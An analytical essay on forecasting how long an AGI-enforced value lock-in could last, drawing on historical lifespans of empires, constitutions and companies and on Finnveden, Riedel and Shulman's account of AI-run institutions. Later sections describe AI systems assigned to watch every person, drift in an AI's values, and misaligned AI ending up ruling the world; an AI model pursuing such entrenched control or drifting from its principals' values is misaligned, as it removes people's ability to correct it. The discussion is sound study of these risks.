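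The hospital can group all the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly lower probability than the second. If the first model's average for this group is 30% and the second's is 50%, at least one must be off by ten points or more. The hospital then counts how many of these patients came back. If 45% did, it raises the first model's predictions for the group by 15 points, lowers the second's by 5, and looks for another group on which they disagree. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error. Since this error can't fall below zero, the process must end, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

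In Roth and Tolbert's example, two fairly accurate models end up within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. This takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients, ignoring constant factors in the formulas.

Two forecasters can't use this method to settle a disagreement about lock-in, because it needs outcomes and no lock-in has begun. The method also assumes that the cases used to correct the models come from the same population as the cases the models will be used on. With records of enough past states, the forecasters might come to agree about states of that kind but still disagree just as much about one run by an AGI. Even in the hospital example, the models may still disagree about one patient in twenty, and a patient unlike the others could easily be one of them. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of this kind of data solves the problem for a single individual.

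### The outside view

Forecasters often discuss reference classes as the "outside view", which means predicting from the results of similar cases. In 1993 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted it with the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case itself. Their example, which EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* repeats, is a team designing a school curriculum. Kahneman was on the team, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After the members made their estimates, one of them recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

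In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this approach works for AI. Hanson had studied four occasions when growth suddenly sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another speedup might be overdue, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

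Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, replied that the outside view is best for problems that come from "a barrel of causally similar problems", where people tend to be too optimistic about the case in front of them. Detailed calculation works when every part of a problem is precisely predictable, even if nothing like it has happened before, as with the path of the first moon rocket. He thought neither approach works for events that change the underlying causes. The best anyone can do then is reason about causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. On this view, someone might be able to argue that a lock-in would last longer than past regimes, but not that it has a 30% chance of lasting a million years.

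Yudkowsky later complained about what he called "reference class tennis". A commenter on the forum LessWrong had classed the belief in self-improving AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which the commenter said had never been right. Hanson's class gave a different forecast. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky offered a third class, the origins of life and of human intelligence, which would suggest a complete break with the past. After the event, people could say that one of these had obviously been the right class. They could do the same with a lock-in, comparing it to the genetic code if it lasted a billion years or to Hitler's Reich if it collapsed after twelve years.

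Hanson answered that he never meant to cut off other arguments, and that the two views differ only in degree. Any comparison leaves out some details, so it should be judged by whether it keeps the ones that matter for its purpose. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (Hanson, 2008) gives the example of a hammer and a mask with similar colours and textures. This resemblance is superficial when estimating the cost of carrying the hammer, but it matters when choosing what to hang on a wall.

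This helps with lock-in, because each class bears on a different question. A stored file is a good comparison for whether the text of the constitution will survive, but not for whether anyone will obey it. To estimate how long the values will stay in force, a forecaster needs both answers and a way to combine them.

Yudkowsky replied that choosing what to compare already requires a view about causes. Hanson could put farming and AI in one class only because he thought the same thing drove growth in both. Hanson said his comparisons came from the study of economic growth, where researchers had tested them for decades. According to MinibearRex's 2012 summary of *Test Near, Apply Far*, he later advised people to avoid concepts that apply only to remote subjects and to rely on those that have proved useful on familiar ones.

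*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, scores both men's incidental predictions and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. This is some evidence for using well-tested concepts. But the predictions were about the period before superintelligence, when most of the old causes still applied, so they don't test which approach is better once those causes change.

### Too many methods under one name

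Part of the confusion comes from the term "outside view." The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once heard someone say that since nobody has seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it has to use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to count. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists things that people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd and doubting anything that sounds weird. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

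Kokotajlo worries that these other methods benefit from the good reputation that reference classes earned in studies of forecasting. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. One reviewer found the distinction too useful to give up and thought that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

His complaint applies to most of the methods in the earlier sections. Someone could describe Gott's rule, an even prior over orders of magnitude or an estimate based on the age of civilisation as the outside view of lock-in. None of these methods uses a count of how similar cases ended, so the success of reference classes in predicting delays to curriculum projects is no reason to trust them.

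### Whether the same causes would act

Yudkowsky asked, among other questions about Hanson's growth jumps, whether "the same causes" are still operating. This suggests judging a reference class's relevance by how much the causes that ended its members would also act on the new case.

The test gives sensible results in the easy cases. Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. The test accepts their earlier essays as a reference class, because whatever delayed those essays will probably delay the next one, even if nobody knows what it is. It rejects the class made up of Flint and the dachshunds that died young, because grouping Flint with those dogs doesn't expose Flint to whatever killed them.

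For a lock-in, the test replaces the choice between classes with questions about causes.

| Class | What often ends its members | When this would matter for a lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| States | Conquest, revolt, disputed succession | If someone can still attack, rebel or inherit power |
| Religions | Conversion, or children who don't take up the faith | If the regime still depends on what people believe |
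| Constitutions | Coups, or replacement by a new text | If whoever controls the weapons can ignore the text |
| Software | Better rivals, or nobody left to maintain it | If the regime would accept a replacement or lose its maintainers |
| Stored files | Decay, deletion, or no machine that can read them | If every copy could fail before anyone repaired one |

A reference class may be a good guide to some causes of collapse but not others, so a forecaster can use only part of it. Suppose 100 fallen regimes lasted a total of 20,000 years, which gives an average hazard of 1 in 200 a year. Disputed successions ended 45 of them, invasions 35, revolts 19 and a natural disaster one. If the forecaster assumes that each cause has a constant hazard, they can count only the causes that could still end a lock-in.

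| Causes that still act | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 in 200 | 0.7% |
| Revolt and disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| Disaster only | 1 in 20,000 | 95% |
| None | No estimate | No estimate |

Every row uses the same records, but the forecast ranges from 0.7% to 95% depending on which causes the forecaster excludes. In the last row, the reference class provides no estimate, which is different from a hazard of zero. A lock-in might end in a way that was impossible for earlier regimes, such as an error that spreads through every copy of the AGI, and 20,000 years of human rule can't show how often that would happen.

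The estimate also gets less reliable as causes are removed. The third row depends on a single disaster, and the 95% confidence interval for the annual hazard runs from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 3,600. At the low end, the regime has a 28% chance of lasting a million years, and at the high end it has practically none.

Ruling out one cause of collapse assumes the others would stay the same. But if invaders often attacked during succession disputes, a regime without such disputes would also face fewer invasions, and the adjustment would be too small. An adjustment can also be too large if it leaves out an opposing factor. Yudkowsky argued that chips would improve faster once machines much quicker than humans designed them. One reader objected that each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and that designers already need more and more help from computers just to keep up the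 pace.

Describing the causes is harder. Suppose kings often fell because their officials stopped following orders. If the officials disobeyed because humans are corruptible, the cause might not apply to AI systems. If they disobeyed because any agent with delegated power may come to pursue other goals, it would apply, and value drift in an AI would be another example. The records fit both descriptions, so the forecaster again has to choose between a narrow class and a broad one, this time for causes.

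Under the causal test, counting past cases only supplies rates for an estimate that depends mainly on causal reasoning. The outside view therefore can't produce a forecast without a theory of how a lock-in works. The test is still an improvement, because people can investigate whether an AI system drifts or whether stored copies decay, while no experiment can show whether a lock-in is "really" a state or a religion.

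But causal reasoning needs a track record too. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character says that people trust engineers' detailed calculations because such calculations have often succeeded before. Nobody has a record like that for million-year regimes. A more useful reference class is past claims that something would last because its builders had removed the usual causes of failure. Optimism, overlooked dangers and other sources of error in those claims could also affect anyone who makes the same claim about a lock-in. Counting how often such claims held up would help show how far to trust a forecaster who rules out causes of failure, though it wouldn't give the lifespan of a lock-in.

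## What past states, institutions and values suggest

Researchers have measured how long hundreds of states and constitutions, and thousands of companies, lasted. None was a value lock-in, but the data show the rates at which ordinary institutions end. Typical lifespans range from about ten years for a public company to three centuries for an empire. The evidence is mixed on whether older institutions are less likely to end than younger ones.

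### Empires and states

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed about 40 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans followed an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years, which implies a constant hazard, meaning that a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end in the next year as a 20-year-old one. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) checked this on 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, very close to the median of 207 expected from an exponential curve with that mean. A statistical test found no significant difference between the data and the curve. Ciliberti points out that this result is consistent with a constant hazard but doesn't prove it.

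Marten Scheffer and colleagues got a different result from 324 premodern states. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a blog post about this research, reports similar results from a second database of 291 societies. Because the risk stayed high after two centuries but stopped growing, a few states lasted far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years until almost nobody is left.

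Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether Chinese dynasties had a maximum lifespan. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) mentions a study of 22 dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which sets no upper limit. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. With only 22 cases, one or two long-lived dynasties can determine which curve fits.

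Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an end. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. MOROS, the database that Scheffer's team used, takes its dates from the periods that historians commonly recognise. Its "ends" include total collapses, coups that brought in new dynasties, and changes of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. The end of the Byzantine state could be dated to 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Turks took it.

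These choices matter most for the longest lifespans. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires include Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Republic of Venice. Kemp left both out of MOROS, along with 28 other polities, because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. If lifespans are exponential with a mean of 298 years, the expected number of empires lasting at least 2,000 years in a sample of 168 is about 0.2. Ciliberti's sample has two that lasted roughly that long, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India. Very long lifespans may be more common than an exponential distribution predicts, or historians may have given one name to several states that ruled the same place in turn.

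The two teams also explain collapse differently. Ciliberti measured each empire's size over time by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones shrank somewhat towards the end, but on average an empire was still close to its usual size when it collapsed. Ciliberti infers that large empires mostly fell to rare outside shocks such as invasions or climate crises. Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, thinks such shocks are often just triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on its internal condition. We can't tell which explanation is right from the lifespans alone, because a constant hazard could come from random shocks or from internal decay offset by some other change.

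### Constitutions, companies and rulers

Written constitutions are easier to date. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitution that an independent state has adopted since 1789. They found 792, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. From these they estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of nineteen years.

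A constitution's risk of ending first rises with age and then falls. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's estimate that the risk peaks at age 15, when about 27 in 1,000 constitutions end each year, and drops to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The risk of divorce in Norwegian marriages follows a similar pattern, peaking in the sixth year. The estimate for constitutions is more useful for showing how the risk changes with age than how large it is, because even if constitutions faced the peak rate from their first day, 60% would reach age 19, which is inconsistent with a median lifespan of 19 years.

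The largest sample is of companies. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. They found a half-life of about ten years in every sector, and a firm's risk of dying was roughly the same at every age. Earlier researchers had argued that young firms are most at risk because they lack experience, or that old ones are because they have accumulated rigid rules. But the study counted a firm as dead once it stopped reporting sales, and 45% of deaths were mergers or acquisitions, while only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. Many of the "dead" firms therefore carried on inside another company, so the half-life mainly measures how long a firm stays independent.

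The study by Daepp and colleagues also shows why researchers have to include cases that haven't ended yet. They got a half-life of seven years when they used only firms that had died by 2009, but between ten and twelve years when they included the survivors, whose final lifespans were still unknown. An estimate of how long constitutions last would also be too low if it used only those that had been replaced.

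The results for individual rulers vary even more. The study of 2,256 leaders that Gott cited found that the risk of losing power falls with time in office. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found a constant risk for Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, with a half-life of ten years. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) looked only at violent deaths, which killed 43 of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius. The risk fell for the first 13 years of a reign, jumped, and then fell again.

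The jump at 13 years may be due to chance, because few emperors ruled that long and Ramos and colleagues chose the breakpoint that best fitted the data. When they added the Byzantine emperors, bringing the total to 175, their best curve had four breakpoints. A curve that flexible can fit chance variation as easily as real changes in risk.

The next table sets out the counts that give both a typical lifespan and the shape of the hazard.

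| What researchers counted | Typical lifespan | Hazard as age increases |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 empires, to 600 CE | Mean of 220 years | Constant |
| 168 empires | Mean of 298 years | Constant |
| 324 premodern states | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then stays level |
| 792 constitutions | Median of 19 years | Rises until age 15, then falls |
| Over 25,000 public companies | Half-life of 10 years | Roughly constant |
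| Chinese emperors' reigns | Half-life of 10 years | Constant |

A regime is most at risk when it is new if its yearly risk of ending falls with age, but if that risk rises, the early years make the regime look more durable than it is. Suppose a state's risk of ending starts at 0.1% a year, climbs steadily to 0.5% by age 200 and then stays there. Founders who assumed that the starting risk was permanent would expect a mean lifespan of 1,000 years, but the true mean is about 270.

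### Cases that never entered the records

Survivorship bias affects every count in the table, because cases that ended too soon for anyone to record them are missing. It can distort both the typical lifespan and how the hazard appears to change with age.

Suppose 1,000 ancient states each faced a constant hazard of 0.5% a year. About 221 of them would end within fifty years. If historians know of only half of these short-lived states, the hazard will appear to be 0.27% a year for the first fifty years and 0.5% after that. A researcher who trusted the records would wrongly conclude that these states became more fragile as they aged.

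This could explain some of the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found. To enter MOROS, a state had to rule more than a single city and have institutions that could function without a charismatic ruler, so a realm that fell apart when its conqueror died might never qualify. These requirements are reasonable, but they exclude some of the earliest failures. A rise that lasts two centuries would be harder to explain this way, since historians are less likely to have missed states that lasted 150 years.

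The company data had a similar problem. Almost no firm in the database died during its first twenty years of coverage, which suggests the compilers had filled in the early period with firms they already knew had survived. Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from 1975 onwards, and their half-life estimates changed by less than two years. The database also includes firms only once they are large enough to sell shares to the public, so it leaves out the many small businesses that fail earlier.

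Lists of very old institutions are distorted in the opposite direction. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company that dates from 578, went into liquidation in 2006. It shows that an institution can last more than 1,400 years, but to estimate how often that happens, we would need to know how many other businesses were operating in 578, and nobody has a list.

Fragile states tend to fail first, which lowers a group's average hazard over time, the opposite effect to missing records. If the average hazard instead stays constant or rises, individual states may be weakening with age. Ageing is therefore more plausible than the table alone suggests, provided that states differ a lot in strength to begin with.

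A better way to detect ageing is to follow one society through several crises. *Resilience* describes such evidence for the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which recovered more slowly from each successive crisis, in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. This comparison doesn't mix strong societies with weak ones, but four crises in one region can't show that states in general age.

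### When the text and the values come apart

All these counts are about institutions, but a value lock-in is about values, and the history of constitutions suggests that the two are only loosely connected. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country, yet Elkins and colleagues describe its pattern of rule in that period as consistently authoritarian. Chile kept the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980, with substantial amendments, after the country returned to democracy. Using constitutions to measure how long political systems last would therefore greatly overcount endings in the Dominican Republic and miss the end of Chile's dictatorship.

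Elkins and colleagues also measured how much constitutions change by comparing them on 92 features. The correlation between a new constitution and the one it replaced was 0.53, so much of the content survives replacement. After a year with amendments, the correlation with the earlier version was 0.98. If each such year changed the text independently of the others, about 31 of them would change it as much as one replacement. A constitution's content can therefore gradually change while its name and date of adoption stay the same.

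The longest-lasting constitutions may survive because they can change. Elkins and colleagues found that flexible amendment procedures reduce the risk that a constitution will be replaced. They argue that ambitious leaders can either amend a constitution that limits them or replace it, and are more likely to amend it if that is easy. An institution that refuses every change in its values can't protect itself this way. The survival records of flexible constitutions are therefore a poor guide to how long such an institution would last. They probably make it look safer than it is, unless it has some other way to deal with people who want change.

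Religions have lasted much longer than constitutions, and their texts have sometimes outlived the practices attached to them. The Dead Sea Scrolls, some of them more than 2,000 years old, include copies of biblical books that are very close to the Hebrew text Jews read today. Much of Leviticus, one of these books, consists of rules for sacrifice. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, the sacrifices there stopped and Jewish worship came to centre on prayer and study, but Jews continued to copy and read the rules.

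Another practice ended without outside force. Deuteronomy requires lenders to cancel debts every seventh year. According to the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, the sage Hillel saw that people were refusing to lend as the seventh year approached. He left the verse unchanged but introduced a document that let lenders hand their claims to a court and still collect the money.

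Whether Hillel changed a value depends on what one thinks the value was. If the value was cancelling debts every seven years, it stopped governing many loans about two thousand years ago. If it was making sure the poor could get help, Hillel may have preserved it by giving up the rule. Judaism has kept some practices, such as a weekly day of rest, for as long as it has kept the text. A forecaster who uses Judaism as a precedent for lock-in can therefore get a lifespan of over two thousand years or a much shorter one, depending on whether they track the text, the rules or the purpose behind them.

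### Six centuries of antisemitism

Values can also outlast institutions. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and killed them. Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* uses these attacks as a sign of strong medieval antisemitism and compares towns with and without them almost 600 years later. The towns with attacks had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party, more deportations after 1933 and more attacks on synagogues. Their residents also wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper. The Holy Roman Empire, which the towns had belonged to in the Middle Ages, ended in 1806.

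Of the 20 pogroms that Voigtländer and Voth counted in the 1920s, 19 took place in towns with a record of medieval violence. How much this means depends on how common such a record was. If 70% of the towns had one, 19 or more of the 20 pogroms would fall in those towns by chance less than 1% of the time. If 90% had one, this would happen 39% of the time.

The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This suggests that local attitudes lasted because families stayed in the same place and passed them on, and that newcomers diluted them. Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether the towns were simply more violent or more drawn to political extremes, but neither explained the results.

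The study measured whether differences between towns persisted. If every town had become less antisemitic at the same rate over the centuries, the worst towns in 1349 would still have been the worst in 1930, and the correlation would be just as strong. A value lock-in requires the values themselves to stay within a narrow set, and a persistent ranking of towns is weak evidence that they did.

The economist Morgan Kelly has a more general objection to studies that link modern differences between places to events centuries ago. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, including wealth, religion and politics. A hundred towns in ten clusters of similar towns therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated towns, but standard statistical methods may treat them as unrelated. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random maps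 in which nearby points had similar values. Standard tests often found a relationship between the two maps and exaggerated its statistical significance by several orders of magnitude.

Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then retested 25 such studies from leading journals with simple controls for geographical trends. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) adds a placebo test that replaces the historical event with random numbers that have a similar geographical pattern. If these numbers predict the modern outcome about as well as the event does, the original correlation is not good evidence that the event mattered.

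This is a serious problem for persistence studies as a group, although it doesn't show that any particular one is wrong. For the German towns, the most convincing comparison would be between close neighbours where only one town attacked its Jewish residents in 1349. Even if the result is sound, it can't provide a hazard rate. The study compares only two periods, six centuries apart, so it can't show whether the prejudice faded steadily or faded early and then stayed constant.

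### Documents that set out an AI's values

The closest precedents for the constitution in MacAskill's picture are the documents in which AI companies describe how they want their models to behave, and the companies have revised these often. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it in February, April, September, October and December 2025, about once every four months. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

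OpenAI's December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, but kept the rule, present since the first version, that a developer's instructions generally outrank a user's. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 constitution explains the reasons behind the values and sets priorities among them. Both include honesty and avoiding harm among Claude's values, so these two broad values continued even though the text of the first constitution lasted less than three years.

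These dates are a poor basis for forecasting how long a lock-in would last, because they come from a period before any lock-in. The companies chose to make these revisions, and Anthropic says in its 2026 constitution that it expects to make more. A forecast based on OpenAI's five revisions in 19 months would assume a hazard of about three a year, at which no version would have any real chance of lasting a decade.

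The dates are more informative about what a lock-in might preserve. If OpenAI had made its first Model Spec permanent in May 2024, it would have locked in a text that it wanted to change nine months later. The people who write such documents still find problems with them every few months, so a regime that froze one early would probably freeze mistakes that they would soon have noticed. A published document is also only a statement of intent. A company can change how it trains the model without changing the text, or revise the text without much effect on the model's behaviour.

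### From centuries to a million years

Claims about lock-in concern lifespans thousands of times longer than any in these records, and extrapolating that far can give almost any answer. The chance that a 200-year-old state lasts another million years is about 1 in 5,000 under Gott's rule, but about 10^−2171 under the constant hazard of 1 in 200 a year from the earlier example.

A constant hazard already gives doubtful answers for much shorter periods. Daepp and colleagues applied their result to companies in general and calculated that, at a hazard of about 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach their hundredth year and none would reach their two hundredth. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. Even within the 60 years of data, a constant hazard matched the records less well at long lifespans.

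Daepp and colleagues fitted another curve to the same firms, and this one levels off, with 7.5% of them never dying. It levels off because it includes a constant for the firms that were still alive when the data ended. They take the need for this constant as a sign that more firms may have extremely long lifespans than a constant hazard would suggest. Both curves fit the observed decades reasonably well, but their estimates of the chance that a company reaches 200 years differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

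A falling hazard doesn't necessarily make very long lifespans likely. Between ages 15 and 50, the hazard for constitutions falls by about 16% each time the age doubles. The next table extends that trend to a million years and compares it with other assumptions. In the last row, 1 in 1,000 states is very stable, with a hazard of 1 in 10 million a year, and the others have a mean lifespan of 200 years.

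| Assumption | Chance that a 200-year-old institution lasts another million years |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean lifespan of 200 years | About 10^−2171 |
| Hazard falls by 16% with each doubling of age | About 10^−980 |
| Gott's rule (hazard falls by 50% with each doubling of age) | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 states is very stable | About 1 in 400 |

The first and last rows give almost the same predictions about recorded history. If very stable states were that rare, a sample of 324 states would have a 72% chance of including none. If it did include one, historians would see a single very old state and couldn't tell whether its hazard was 1 in 10 million a year or 1 in 10,000, because even at the higher hazard it would have a 61% chance of lasting through all five thousand years of written records. At that hazard, though, it would have practically no chance of lasting a million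 years.

This is why no historical sample can test the far tail of the distribution, the small share of lifespans much longer than any observed. The 324 premodern states add up to roughly 65,000 years of rule. To show with 95% confidence that some kind of state has at least even odds of lasting a million years, researchers would need about 4.3 million years of combined rule without a single collapse, assuming a constant hazard. That would take some 860 states that all began when writing did and still rule today. Even then, the conclusion would hold only if the hazard stayed as low for the next 995,000 years as it had been for the first 5,000.

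## Whether AI would remove the causes of past change

The causes that ended past regimes might show how long a lock-in would last, even though the lifespans of those regimes can't. To make a mechanism-based estimate, researchers list what could end a regime and judge how likely each cause is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this approach in *AGI and Lock-in*, arguing that AGI could remove each of four causes that have toppled or transformed governments. They have in mind an AGI-based institution, in which AI systems built to pursue its goals do all the essential work. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself.

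### Invasion, old age, invention and revolt

Foreign intervention has ended many states. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a regime without fighting it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government decided it needed them. A world government would face no foreign states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it, and don't predict that it will form. They add that a world government hasn't been technologically possible for long, so we can infer little from the fact that nobody has formed one yet.

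Ageing and death change regimes because successors often want something different, and in democracies each generation of voters replaces the last. AGI systems wouldn't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. But people disagree about how much past change came from ageing. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, he gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had succeeded. By contrast, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Sandberg told the podcast that dictators rule for about 12 years on average, and that most are removed by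 people around them.

An average can hide extreme cases, though. If one dictator in a hundred ruled for 400 extra years and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by only four years. Records of past dictators can't rule this out, because all of those dictators were mortal.

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to stop once there is nothing important left to invent. It could stop much earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group with different values overtake it.

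Internal rebellion takes two forms. In one, soldiers or security forces join a coup or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. In the other, rebels become strong enough to defeat a regime whose forces stay loyal. A regime with more AI systems than people could guard against this by assigning one to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average income worldwide. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the faster rate, the cost would drop to about $290 a year within ten years.

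These answers replace the risk of human disloyalty with the risk that the AI systems themselves develop different goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of this problem. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive ways of checking them because it would have no rivals to keep up with. They expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if people never learn to control AI systems' goals, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue in that case either.

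### Copies that outvote errors

An AI system consists of data, so a storage error could in principle change its values. Digital error correction can make such errors extremely rare. The simplest method keeps several copies of each bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value. With three copies, the bit is lost only if two flip between resets. If each copy has a small probability p of flipping in that time, the chance of losing the bit is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. With five copies, three have to flip, and the chance is about 10p³.

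Suppose p is 1 in 100 billion, and a regime checks its copies every day. It wants to preserve a petabyte of data, or 8 quadrillion bits, for a billion years.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit on a given day | Wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10^11 | About half, which leaves only noise |
| 3 | 1 in 3 × 10^21 | About 900,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10^32 | Almost certainly none (a 1 in 34,000 chance of any) |

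Five times the storage is a modest requirement for keeping a few crucial minds intact for a billion years, and more efficient codes need less. The regime can also protect computation from errors by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the regime would also need to spread its copies around the world. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and it can rebuild a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in a billion years is then about 0.04%. But suppose something also has a 1 in a million chance each year of ruining every site at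 once, such as a faulty update sent to all of them. Then the data will almost certainly be lost within a billion years, and adding more sites won't help.

### Drift in a mind with no errors

Error correction reverses accidental changes to data, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from a system working correctly. An AI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about the world, and learning changes the AI. If its goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change, preserving that file would be enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a separation may be possible, but they point out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI does the same, new experiences might occasionally shift its values. A goal also depends on the concepts used to state it. If a constitution protects "persons" and the AI's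 idea of a person changes, what the constitution protects changes too.

Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but its values also change and "it consistently rots". Programmers say a program rots when it stops working properly because the machines, file formats and users around it have changed while it stayed the same. A regime could therefore face this problem even if it preserved its enforcer's software exactly.

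A reader of Hanson's review replied that firms do age, because founders leave and their knowledge gets lost or diluted. If so, organisations may change mainly because their members do, and AGI could remove that cause. The point about software still stands, because software has no members to replace. To stop an old program from rotting, someone has to either update it, which risks changing its values, or keep its surroundings the same.

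Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main remedy is to consult reset copies of an AI, much as the regime MacAskill describes reloads its original AGI. When an important or unfamiliar question comes up, the institution tells a fresh copy only what it needs to judge the case. Because the result might depend on how the case is presented, the institution starts many copies, gives them the facts and arguments in different orders, and has them discuss the answer. Other AI systems do the everyday work, and the institution frequently resets them too or has less experienced copies supervise them.

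The briefing is a weak point because, after half a million years, a fresh copy might need to learn a great deal before it could understand a case, and that learning could shift its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that it can be unclear whether a change is drift or a proper response to new facts. They suggest treating it as a warning sign if an uninformed copy hears a fair summary of what the informed copy wants and is sure that this would break a rule the uninformed copy never wanted broken.

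Voting among copies also removes only random mistakes. If eleven copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority gets about one case in 3,400 wrong. But if one case in ten involves an argument that misleads every copy, the majority gets all of those cases wrong, however many copies vote.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that when the copies can't settle a case, a cautious institution could choose a safe option, even if it isn't the best, and avoid the troublesome argument afterwards. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy or all technological progress so that its AI systems never faced a new kind of question, but this might trap the regime on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. To block only the dangerous arguments, the regime would need a filter that could recognise them without being persuaded by them, which seems hard for arguments nobody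 has thought of yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

### Trained values in today's language models

Researchers can now test part of this. They give a language model a value, then train it further or use it for a long time, and check whether the value is still there.

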